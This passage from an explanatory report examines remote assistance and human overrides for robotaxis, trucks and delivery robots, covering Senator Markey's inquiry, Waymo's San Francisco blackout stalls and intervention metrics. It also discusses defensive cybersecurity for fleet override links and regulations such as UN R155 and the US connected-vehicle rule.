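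They also don't show what he would have done in a car without BlueCruise. People look at navigation screens while driving manually too, but a manual driver who looked away for almost five seconds would probably start to drift out of the lane, which might make them look up. BlueCruise removed that cue by keeping the car centred. This makes the NTSB's explanation plausible, but one crash isn't enough to measure how much the automation added to the risk.

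### Why cases cannot give rates

Tesla does not disclose how often its remote staff drive its cars, so outsiders cannot calculate how often those attempts end in a collision. Five collisions in 500 attempts would be a rate of one in 100, which would be alarming for manoeuvres at walking pace, but five in 50,000 would be one in 10,000, which might be acceptable.

Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but an intervention that went well would not have produced a report. Motorhead compares Tesla's reports with more than 2,700 from Waymo and Zoox, none of which describe a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. Waymo says its staff don't drive its cars remotely, so the absence of such crashes doesn't show that they would drive better than Tesla's staff.

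Counts of failures are incomplete too. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, from the NTSB. A module in the San Antonio car should have recorded the car's view of the road, but it saved nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data on crashes with partial automation are probably not comprehensive.

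Detection also varies by city. Austin's school buses have cameras that automatically catch cars passing illegally, and the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars by late November 2025. In Atlanta, according to Koopman, reports depended on somebody noticing. More reports from Austin therefore don't necessarily mean that Waymo drove worse there. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it considered earlier incidents likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

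Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school bus laws. That could be right, but the estimate depends on what share of each group's violations is discovered. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in the January incident had human drivers, but that doesn't settle the comparison either, since investigators chose the incident because the sixth was a Waymo.

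Successful overrides are the hardest to count. In San Antonio, a woman driving a Chevrolet saw a stationary Honda and changed lanes to avoid it. Investigators know about her only because the Ford behind her, which was using BlueCruise, hit the Honda. If the Ford's driver had looked up and changed lanes too, there would have been no crash to investigate and no record that the driver had intervened when BlueCruise missed the Honda.

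## Operating records of driverless fleets

Companies that run driverless vehicles can record every time their remote staff step in, including the successful interventions that crash reports leave out. These records could show whether remote help is rare or routine and whether a fleet has enough staff to provide it, but very little of this information is public.

### Senator Markey's inquiry

On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office analysed the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven companies refused to say how often their remote staff intervene.

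They gave different reasons. Aurora (2026) answered only that the frequency varies. May Mobility warned that companies' figures aren't comparable and could mislead, Nuro cited security and confidentiality, and Tesla and Waymo cited trade secrets. Waymo added that the number of requests would mean little, because its cars resolve the vast majority before anyone answers. That argument seems to support publishing the number of requests and the number answered more than it supports withholding both.

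Motional published a breakdown of its remote interactions but not the total number. In 2022, about 90% of them helped a car past an unusual stationary obstacle, and by 2026 about 6% did. The software has presumably become better at passing obstacles, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

Markey also asked about crashes and near misses that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said it had none. Waymo declined to answer. Five weeks earlier, one of its remote assistants had wrongly cleared a car to pass a school bus in Austin.

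The companies disclosed more about their staff and data links. The table combines their letters with their later answers to Markey's office.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Driving licence | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | US, except for a few staff with a physical disability | 300 ms to the staff, 80 ms back |
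| Nuro | United States | US | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | US, held for at least three years | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | US or Philippine | Median of 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for the Philippines |
| Zoox | United States | US | 333 ms at worst |

Markey's office treats the range of latencies as a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. Tesla's latency is therefore the most important missing figure, because its staff sometimes drive the cars remotely. Tesla says they can start only when the car is stationary, and that its system checks the connection quality first.

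Waymo told Markey that the network route matters more than physical distance, noting that its two American centres have the same latency despite being over 1,000 miles apart. Distance also matters across an ocean. A signal in optical fibre takes at least 55 milliseconds to travel the 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco to Manila, more than half of the extra delay that Waymo reports. That extra delay matters little when the car is stationary.

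Licences are a more reasonable worry. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and Markey argues that a foreign licence doesn't show they know American road rules. Waymo says it trains them in local rules, recertifies every assistant every six months and reserves the most complex emergencies for American staff. The assistant who made the Austin mistake worked in Michigan, so keeping all the work in the United States would not have prevented it.

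All seven companies replied that their automated driving systems drive safely without help and can reject bad advice. Aurora says that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox says its robotaxi would not act on outdated advice that conflicts with actual conditions. In the Austin incident, however, a car accepted a dangerous answer.

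The claim about driving without help is harder to dismiss, although a car that stops and waits may block the road until somebody answers.

In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate. He was also drafting a bill to set standards for latency and for remote staff's location and qualifications, and to require more reporting.

### How 70 people serve 3,000 cars

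In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. This is possible because assistants respond to requests instead of watching particular cars. A car sends its request to a shared pool of assistants, and a free one with the right certification answers it.

The ratio is little guide to how often the cars request help. Waymo's fleet was driving about four million miles a week, or 24,000 miles an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people working nonstop could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or one every 2.8 miles. The actual rate could be anywhere below that. The ratio may also have changed. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* later put the fleet at more than 3,800 cars but still used the February staffing figure.

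Sharing assistants works well as long as cars ask for help at different times. Suppose 20 assistants serve 800 cars and take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car drives for 40 minutes between requests on an ordinary day, the fleet sends about 20 requests a minute. The assistants are then busy half the time, and a car almost never has to wait.

Then a power cut puts out the traffic lights, and each car needs help after every 10 minutes of driving. The 800 cars begin to send 80 requests a minute, twice as many as the assistants can answer. The queue grows, but not indefinitely, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. It levels off when 400 cars are stationary and the other 400 are sending 40 requests a minute. Once the assistants are working flat out, the average stop is

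average stop = cars ÷ answers per minute − driving time between requests

In this case that is 800 ÷ 40 − 10, or 10 minutes. The table adds two variations, and all the numbers are invented.

| Case | Answers per minute, at most | Driving time between requests | Average stop | Cars stopped at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 20 assistants | 40 | 40 min | 0.5 min | About 10 |
| Power cut, 20 assistants | 40 | 10 min | 10 min | 400 |
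| Power cut, 30 assistants | 60 | 10 min | 3.3 min | 200 |
| Power cut, 20 assistants who need 60 s per answer | 20 | 10 min | 30 min | 600 |

Each car needs help four times as often as usual, but the average stop lasts 20 times as long. Ten more assistants would cut the average stop by two-thirds. The average stop would triple if assistants needed twice as long to judge a confusing scene.

The calculation optimistically assumes that a stationary car doesn't block others. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking each other. Answering requests in the order they arrive could then fail, because a car at the back can't use its answer until the one in front has moved. Smith has also seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and suggests that they can lengthen delays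 even more than a staff shortage would.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it was first deploying its cars, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

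The afternoon can be reconstructed from two filings with the state's public utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) submitted one, and SFMTA wrote the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Waymo's cars meet dark signals and cross them without notable problems |
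| 2.20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5.14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5.43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
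| 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time |

Waymo's cars handled the conditions for about five hours. After requests surged, the company took almost another hour to suspend the service. The worst period for the city came after the suspension, because cars already stuck still had to wait for an answer or for someone to retrieve them.

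Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in its filing, and 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. That is about 1.9 stops per car, though some cars may have stopped several times and others not at all. Accounts often overstate the number of cars that stalled. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis did, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives a similar number.

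The figure is rough even as a count of stops. It excludes stops shorter than two minutes and, according to Waymo, includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the others, which numbered at most 64 according to SFMTA and at least 63 according to SFCTA.

Waymo at first claimed that even these totals were confidential, but released them six weeks after the blackout. It has not given the city the length or location of each stop. The totals count a stop of 121 seconds the same as one of an hour, so the city can't work out how long cars typically waited.

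SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving self-driving vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six the previous Saturday. Waymos blocked public transport in seven of them, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The agency acknowledges it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It believes its figures are far too low because staff were too busy to write reports. Emergency operators took 3,978 calls that day, 43% more than average.

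Those operators also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, spending two hours and 36 minutes on them in total, most of it on hold. The hotline is supposed to help when a car is stuck, but it became overloaded at the same time as remote assistance. Dispatchers had similar trouble on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

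Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes Koopman describing the blackout as an apparent "operational management failure". That fits the evidence, since the cars could mostly handle dark signals but the company had too few people to answer their requests for confirmation. Smith objects on more basic grounds that Level 3 may describe a car better than Level 4 if it waits for help by pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not. A car stuck in a junction does seem to need a person as its fallback, which supports his argument.

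Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and can mark an area as having a power cut. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Waymo manager told a city hearing in March 2026 that cars informed of an outage no longer need to ask about dark signals. In the invented example, this change would remove most of the 80 requests a minute, while doubling the staff would only just keep up with them.

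Cars that no longer request a check lose whatever protection it provided, although Waymo presumably judged this to be small. The change also deals only with dark signals, while an earthquake or a wildfire evacuation would create different problems for the cars. Waymo says it has also improved its general emergency response, with more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing urgent problems. According to SFCTA, Waymo would not say at the hearing when it would have enough capacity to respond faster, or how many remote operators it has for each car.

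The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) wants regulators to require emergency plans that expand as each fleet grows, and joint exercises to test them. An exercise could simulate a few hundred cars requesting remote help within ten minutes and measure how long the last car waits, which can't be determined from a staffing ratio.

### The delivery robot that drives 99.2% alone

Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery service Baemin, has used robots called Dilly to deliver groceries from a shop in Seoul's Gangnam district since February 2025. In December 2026 the company announced that the robots cover 99.2% of their travel distance without human intervention. The Korea Times headline, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026), gives this figure as a share of journeys, but the article itself gives it as a share of distance.

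The same confusion arose in August. The Korea Times' *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (2026) reported that 99% of the robot's "services" had needed no human, while Asia Today's *배민, 배달 로봇 딜리 신모델 B마트 배달 현장 투입* reported that the robot had covered more than 99% of its distance without one. The December announcement suggests that Asia Today was right.

If 99% of deliveries needed no help, a person would step in on one delivery in a hundred. If 99.2% of the distance needed no help, people could step in far more often. For example, if each delivery involved 2 km of driving, people would be involved for 16 metres of it on average. That could mean one road crossing on every delivery, or a 160-metre stretch on one delivery in ten. If a robot stops, waits for a remote answer and then drives on by itself, the intervention may add nothing to the distance with human involvement.

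Woowa Brothers also says that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level, but does not give either rate. The total number of interventions has probably risen. Monthly autonomous distance grew 125-fold, from 56 km to over 7,000 km, and the average distance per order increased by 17%, so the robots probably make about 107 times as many deliveries. At an eighth of the initial rate, that would mean roughly 13 times as many interventions.

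One operator can now oversee more than 20 delivery robots, up from two or three. Segye Ilbo's *배민 배달로봇 ‘딜리’ 상용화 2년…99.2% 스스로 달린다* explains that operators used to watch their robots constantly, whereas the system now sends them only the situations that need remote action. This is similar to Waymo's arrangement and has the same weakness if many robots need help at once. Nobody may be watching, either, when a robot makes a mistake it doesn't detect.

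A stranded robot is less of a problem than a stranded car. The latest Dilly robot weighs under 100 kg and travels at no more than 15 km/h, so stopping where it is will usually do little harm. An operator who can safely supervise 20 of them may not be able to do the same for 20 vans.

The American company Serve Robotics has reported a similar improvement, saying that new software cut its supervisors' interventions by a third (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*). Without a starting figure, this could mean a fall from three interventions per delivery to two, or from three per thousand deliveries to two.

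### Vans and lorries

Aurora was the only truck operator in Markey's inquiry, and it gave neither an intervention rate nor the number of its remote staff. These staff can send a truck guidance but can't drive it. They work 12-hour day or night shifts for three or four days in a row. May Mobility's remote staff work shifts of under eight hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work.

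Whether a 12-hour shift is too long depends partly on how often an assistant gets requests from trucks, and that figure is missing. An assistant who gets a request every few minutes may tire, while one who gets two a night may struggle to stay alert, as Bainbridge would have predicted. Aurora has a programme to manage fatigue and lets staff report it without penalty, but it has published no results.

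Delivery vans, like the one that held up the buses in Xi'an, fall somewhere between the robots in Seoul and Aurora's lorries. Outsiders could judge whether the vans' operators employ enough people only if the operators reported how long vans wait for help and how often someone has to travel to one.

### Distance, interventions and harm averted

Companies and their critics often treat different measures of human help as interchangeable. In his original letter, Senator Edward J. Markey cites a former Waymo operator who reportedly had to intervene about 30 times a day. For 2020, Waymo publicly reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles. Markey calls the discrepancy unexplained. Perhaps the operator was counting every intervention, while the public figure covered a much narrower category.

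Two invented fleets show how far the measures can diverge. Each makes 1,000 deliveries of 2 km.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 800 | 20 |
| Distance covered in each | 20 m | 800 m |
| Share of distance driven alone | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Interventions per delivery | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Interventions that averted harm | 2 | 10 |

The two fleets drive the same share of their distance without human help, and Fleet B has one-fortieth as many interventions per delivery as Fleet A. But Fleet A's staff mostly approve crossings that the robots would have made safely anyway, while half of Fleet B's interventions prevent harm. Without its remote staff, Fleet B would be more dangerous than Fleet A.

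Share of distance describes how much of the driving the software does, and interventions per delivery helps a company decide how many people to employ. Only a comparison between the number of interventions that averted harm and the number that caused it relates directly to safety. This comparison is also the hardest to make, because someone has to establish what the vehicle would have done without help. A company could replay each recorded scene in a simulator without the human input, but the result would depend on how the company expected pedestrians and other drivers to react.

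Waymo says in its letter to Markey that its cars may ask for help even when they can confidently proceed. Many of the answers its assistants gave during the blackout may therefore not have prevented any problems, and the cars held up traffic while they waited for them.

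## Tampering with the override of a delivery fleet

The data link that lets staff rescue a stranded van could also let an intruder stop the van, move it or cut it off from help. A driver can usually still brake if a car's software goes wrong, but a delivery van with nobody aboard may have no override except the link, so the fleet's operator has to protect the link as carefully as the brakes.

### Four ways to lose an override

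The table lists four ways a fleet operator can lose an override and matches each with the closest threats in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the UN's rules on vehicle cybersecurity. The matches are approximate because the regulation doesn't organise its list of threats around overrides.

| Loss | Example | Closest threats in Regulation 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Something blocks the override | An operator presses "stop", but the command never reaches the van | Attacks that disable servers or overload communication channels |
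| Something triggers it falsely | Vans halt in traffic although nothing is wrong | Manipulation of functions for operating vehicles remotely |
| The wrong person uses it | A former employee's account still works | Abuse of privileges by staff, unauthorised access to servers |
| It appears to work when it doesn't | The screen shows "stopped" while the van is rolling | Interference with monitoring, deletion or manipulation of event logs |

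An override that only appears to work is especially dangerous because staff have no reason to try anything else. They can keep the vans in the depot if they know that the stop command is not working, but if the screen wrongly shows a van as "stopped", they may tell a technician that it is safe to step in front of it.

A manufacturer can also give false assurance. In February 2026 a spokesperson for DJI, a Chinese drone maker that also sells robot vacuums, told The Verge that the company had fixed a security flaw the week before. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* reports that about thirty minutes later the engineer Sammy Azdoufal showed that thousands of its vacuums were still sending him live data. Drivers of private cars can also deceive the monitoring system. In 2018 NHTSA ordered a company to stop selling Autopilot Buddy, a gadget that suppressed Tesla's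 reminders to hold the wheel.

Protecting against one loss can make another more likely. For example, requiring two managers to approve every stop makes it harder for an intruder to halt a van, but also harder for an operator who has just seen a child run into the road.

### Why one fault can reach every van

Suppose a company has 1,000 vans, and an intruder has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting into any one of them on a given day. If the vans are independent, the company can expect to lose control of one van every ten days, and seldom more than one at a time. If all the vans take commands from a single server with the same one-in-10,000 chance, an intruder will get in only about once in 27 years, but will then reach all 1,000. The long-run average is the same, but a city can cope with one hijacked van every ten days much more easily than with 1,000 on one afternoon.

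If dispatchers share an account that can command every van in a city, one stolen password exposes all of those vans, and the records won't show who used the account. Besides a server, the vans share software, so a tampered update could reach all of them. Waymo's faulty school-bus update, which involved no tampering, reached more than 3,000 cars.

A fault in a shared server can expose many machines at once. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that Azdoufal was trying to steer a robot vacuum with a games controller when he found he could control about 6,700 of them around the world. DJI's servers did not properly restrict who could access which machine.

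Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* considers a mass shutdown a more realistic danger than remote steering, because an attacker would have to get through several layers of security to reach a car's steering or brakes. This argument is weaker for a delivery van whose operator uses remote driving, because the van accepts steering commands over the network by design and its safety depends on checking who sends them. A fleet that uses only remote assistance gives an intruder less control, although a wrong answer can still do harm, as it did beside the school bus in Austin.

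### When every vehicle stops at once

Stopping is usually safest for one faulty van, but a false stop across a whole fleet is itself harmful. Something close to this happened in Wuhan in March 2026, when robotaxis froze, apparently without an attacker. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

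*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026) attributes the stoppage more specifically to a lost connection with the cloud platform, which triggered the cars' minimal risk strategy and made them stop where they were. Several drivers ran into the back of them. Passengers got no effective help from the SOS button or the phone on the rear screen, so traffic police had to rescue them. Baidu's service in Wuhan remained suspended for more than three months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China had restored its suspended robotaxi authorisations by late July.

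Clearing the road could take a long time if the vehicles can't be restarted remotely. Ten crews that each need half an hour per van would take 25 hours to clear 500 stationary vans.

California now requires companies to report how long each immobilised vehicle stood in a traffic lane, whether it blocked emergency services and whether several of the company's vehicles stopped together. But a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, according to the California State Assembly overview. Of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo reported from the San Francisco blackout, at most 64 would apparently have qualified. A false mass stop that ended when the vans reconnected might therefore barely appear in the state's data.

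### Flaws in hospital and restaurant robots

The best-documented security flaws in delivery fleets are in indoor robots. In December 2021, the security company Cynerio found five flaws in the server that controls TUG robots, which Aethon sells to hospitals to carry medicines, meals and supplies. The server did not properly check who was giving it commands. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the American government's cybersecurity agency, warned that an intruder could gain full control of the robots' functions. The intruder could then have cancelled deliveries, tied up lifts or opened drawers.

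Most hospitals that used the robots had two to three dozen, and Cynerio estimated that thousands were in service, according to CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs*. Aethon had a patch ready by April 2022, about four months after the flaws were discovered. It also checked that firewalls were active wherever hospitals used the system. Neither company found evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

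Pudu, a Chinese company, makes robots that deliver food in restaurants and goods in hospitals and offices. On 12 August 2025 a security researcher reported that Pudu's control system checked whether users had logged in but not whether the robots belonged to them. BobDaHacker (2025) wrote in *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* that a user could send other people's robots to new places and change their settings. The flaw affected all of the company's robots. Briefly's *Chinese Pudu robots found open to hijacking* puts the fleet at more than 100,000 in over 1,000 cities.

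Pudu had fixed the flaw by 29 August, 17 days after the first report. BobDaHacker at first accused the company of ignoring the warnings until its customers complained. After a meeting with Pudu, the researcher published a correction saying that the first emails had not reached the right people and that Pudu had begun work once it saw the report. Pudu then set up a dedicated address for security reports, a simple way to avoid such delays.

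Repair times may have differed partly because of where the software runs. Pudu could probably fix its central system once for all customers, while Aethon had to make sure that each hospital's server received the new version. A fault in a shared server can also spread quickly to all the customers who use it.

These robots are slow, and a road van with the same flaw could do much more damage. The two cases show that one missing check can expose a large fleet. They aren't evidence of how common such flaws are in road vans, because researchers tend to publish the weaknesses they find and seldom write about systems that pass their tests.

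### Has anyone hijacked a road delivery fleet?

By early December 2026, no hostile remote takeover of a road delivery fleet had been publicly confirmed. This is only modestly reassuring, because an operator might mistake an attack for an ordinary outage or choose not to disclose it.

The known attacks on American delivery robots are mostly physical. People have kicked the robots, tipped them over and, in Miami, tried to throw one off a bridge, according to The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first*, which puts the number in use by autumn 2026 at about 5,000.

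Security researchers have shown that taking remote control of other machines can endanger people. Andreas Makris, working from Germany, took control of Yarbo robot lawnmowers and nearly ran over an editor of The Verge in the United States, according to the OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026). His demonstration is not evidence that criminals have carried out such attacks.

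An attack on the Russian alarm company Delta stranded owners of ordinary cars without the attackers needing to drive any of them. On 26 January 2026, customers could not unlock their cars, or could get in but not start them. CNews's *В России массовый сбой автомобильных сигнализаций* (2026) reports that some also complained that they couldn't reach the company by phone. Delta confirmed a large external attack on its computer systems.

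In *Control Plane Under Attack*, the security company Upstream concludes from a server outage of this kind that equipment in a vehicle may work autonomously, but legitimate users can still be helpless if every override depends on a server. A delivery van needs some way for a person beside it to intervene when that server is down.

### Checking who sent a command

A van can authenticate a command with a secret key. The sender's computer uses the key to calculate a short code from the command, and the van checks the code before acting. If the code also covers the command's timestamp and the van's identity, an intruder can't pass off an old command as new or redirect it to a different van.

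Authentication establishes which account sent the command. The system must also check authorisation, meaning whether that account may give that command to that van. Pudu's control system lacked this second check.

Neither check stops a dishonest employee with genuine access, or an intruder who has stolen an employee's login. A company can reduce the damage by closing old accounts promptly and limiting each dispatcher to the vans in one district. It also has to protect its security keys, because one leaked key can affect every machine that shares it. According to The Edge Singapore, the research group Insikt found flaws in several Unitree robots, including security keys built into their software.

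Authentication can also block a legitimate override. If a company forgets to renew a digital certificate, every van might reject the stop command at the same time. The company therefore needs a way to restore access that has been tested and is as secure as the normal login.

### Limiting what one command can do

A dispatcher who sees smoke coming from a van needs to stop it immediately but doesn't need to be able to drive it. If the company separates the two permissions and gives dispatchers only the one for stopping, someone who steals a dispatcher's account can't drive a van through a crowd. The thief could still halt the entire fleet unless the company also limits how many vans one account can stop.

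Suppose one person can stop at most 20 vans a minute, and a second person must approve anything faster. If staff notice a false stop after three minutes, it will have affected 60 vans instead of all 1,000. But if an update has left all the vans unable to detect pedestrians and nobody can give the second approval, stopping the fleet will take 50 minutes. A company with such a limit needs two authorised people on duty whenever its vans are running.

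For many faults, a fleet-wide command would do less harm if the vans pulled in at the next safe place instead of stopping in their lanes. A van that can no longer detect pedestrians should stop immediately, so staff need both options.

California's emergency geofencing messages create a similar problem. A false message could clear delivery vans out of a district, and the company has only two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The California DMV warns that a company may lose its permit if its vehicles violate an order. This gives the company a strong incentive to obey a message before checking it, so it should verify the sender automatically.

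### A stop that works without the network

A local stop, such as a protected button on the outside of a van, can cut power to the motor and apply the brakes even if the driving computer has failed. It should not share a computer, battery or data link with the driving system. When somebody presses the button, the van can alert the operator and require a safety check before driving on.

A passer-by could press the button for fun, and the way people treat pavement robots suggests that some would. But each press stops only one van, and the person pressing has to be standing beside it. The button's main limitation is that nobody can safely reach it on a van travelling at 40 km/h.

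If vans stop in their lanes whenever they lose their connection, anyone who disrupts the network can stop many of them at once. 数智研究社 reports that a draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, would require the driving system to handle unstable communications or failed remote assistance by itself.

Letting vans drive on to a safe parking place keeps them from all stopping in traffic at once, but a van allowed five minutes to park can travel 2.1 km at 25 km/h without a working remote stop. A fixed time limit and a lower speed would reduce that risk, though the van would still depend on its own sensors.

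### Testing the override and keeping honest records

A tamper-evident log helps investigators tell whether someone has changed the record of an override. Each entry contains a code that the computer calculates partly from the previous entry, so changing one entry breaks the sequence from that point on. Copies in a separate system make it harder to delete the latest entries or replace the whole log.

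Such a log doesn't prevent an attack, and somebody has to inspect it. It can also contain a false entry if an intruder controls the computer that writes it, so after a stop command the company should compare the van's reported status with an independent measurement of its wheel speed.

Regular tests can reveal a broken override before anyone needs it. A test should start at the operator's console and end with the van's wheels stopped, since a test of the brakes alone would miss a faulty account or server. The depot is the safest place to run the test, before the van starts work.

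Testing only a few vans can give false confidence. If 50 vans in a fleet of 1,000 cannot stop on command, a random test of 20 has about a 35% chance of missing all of them. Testing 60 reduces that chance to about 4%. Even a test of every van shows only that the override worked that day, so the company should repeat the tests after software updates.

### UN Regulations 155 and 156

Regulation 155 requires a vehicle manufacturer to have a cyber security management system, a set of procedures for finding and treating risks from development until the last vehicle of that type leaves service. An approval authority assesses the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority must also test a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the protections it documented.

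The manufacturer must consider threats to its servers as well as to the vehicle, including misuse by staff. It must detect attacks, keep data that investigators can analyse, and report to the authority at least once a year. The authority can withdraw the certificate if the response is inadequate. The manufacturer must act on serious weaknesses "within a reasonable timeframe", so whether 17 days or four months is fast enough could be disputed.

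UN R155 has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. It covers cars, goods vehicles, trailers and light vehicles with at least one electronic control unit. It can therefore apply to a road delivery van, but probably not to a pavement robot.

Its main duties fall on the manufacturer. If a delivery company buys well-protected vans but lets its dispatchers share one password, approval of the vans won't necessarily prevent misuse. The operator also needs its own security checks.

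UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates, both in a workshop and over a mobile network, according to the software company itemis. The manufacturer must be able to identify the software versions that affect a vehicle's approval and assess whether an update changes that approval. The regulation matters for an override because an update could alter the stop command on every van overnight.

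A presentation by Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, lists further safeguards for updates over the network. The vehicle must have enough power to finish an update and be able to restore its previous software if the update fails. If updating while driving might be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle until the update is complete.

These safeguards work best against an update that fails to install, but an update can install correctly and still contain a dangerous error, as Waymo's did. The manufacturer must verify and validate an update before release, but a cautious company would also install it on a few vans and test their overrides before sending it to the rest.

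The United States doesn't use UN approvals. Since 2018, California has required driverless test vehicles to meet industry standards for defending against cyberattacks. A later draft called for self-diagnostic systems that detect and respond to attacks, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *California DMV to require cyber certification for autonomous cars* (2024).

### The American rule on connected-vehicle suppliers

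The US government also restricts who may supply the technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fears that China or Russia could force a supplier to hand over data or allow remote access to American vehicles. BIS's *Connected Vehicles* describes a rule that covers finished vehicles, communication systems and automated driving software with a sufficient connection to either country.

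| What the rule restricts | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Sale of connected vehicles by Chinese- or Russian-linked companies | From model year 2027 |
| Import or sale of vehicles with covered software from such companies | From model year 2027 |
| Import of their communication hardware | From model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

Importers and manufacturers must declare each year that they comply, and they can apply for permission to make an otherwise prohibited sale. In June 2026 Polestar lost its authorisation to sell new cars in the United States from the 2027 model year, according to Brown's *Polestar Barred from U.S. Market Under Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026). AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that Ford has sought permission to keep importing its China-built Lincoln Nautilus.

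The BIS rule covers vehicles under 10,001 pounds, so it includes a delivery fleet's small road vans but not its articulated lorries. Mondaq's *BIS issues final rule to address connected vehicle national security concerns* says a company that adds an automated driving system to a finished vehicle counts as a manufacturer. BIS planned a separate proposal for commercial vehicles.

Some evidence supports the concern about remote access. Carscoops reports that a Norwegian investigation found that manufacturers of Chinese-built electric buses retained access to certain systems over a mobile connection. The authorities worried that a foreign actor could use this access to shut the buses down, though the investigation did not find that anyone had done so.

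The rule may remove one way for a hostile government to tamper with a fleet, but operators still need the ordinary defences. A supplier's nationality is a poor guide to the quality of its access checks, and an American company can leave an old account open or send a faulty update to its whole fleet. The rule also exempts vehicles already on the road, firmware that directly controls a hardware device and most open-source software.

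### Easy for a responder, easy for an intruder

On 15 June 2026, a DoorDash delivery robot called Dot drove into a police operation in Chandler, Arizona, despite officers' warnings. It then stopped, and the police had to contact DoorDash and wait for a technician to take it away in a truck, according to Geo News' *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026). The company said the robot had waited safely, but a simple control for moving it would have been more useful to the officers.

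If any officer can operate that control without training or a password, a thief may be able to operate it too. A secret code shared by all responders would be a poor compromise. Suppose 10,000 officers know the code, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one reveals it that year is 63%. After a leak, the company would have to change the code on every van and tell every officer the new one.

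Individual credentials are easier to cancel than shared ones, but an officer from the next town might not have one. The credential check also has to work without the network, or the outage that stranded the van could also block the officer's access. Regulation 155 leaves the conditions of access for authorised parties to other laws.

A better approach is to match the check to the harm that each power could do.

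| Power | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| Stop one van from beside it | No password, but an immediate alert and a log entry |
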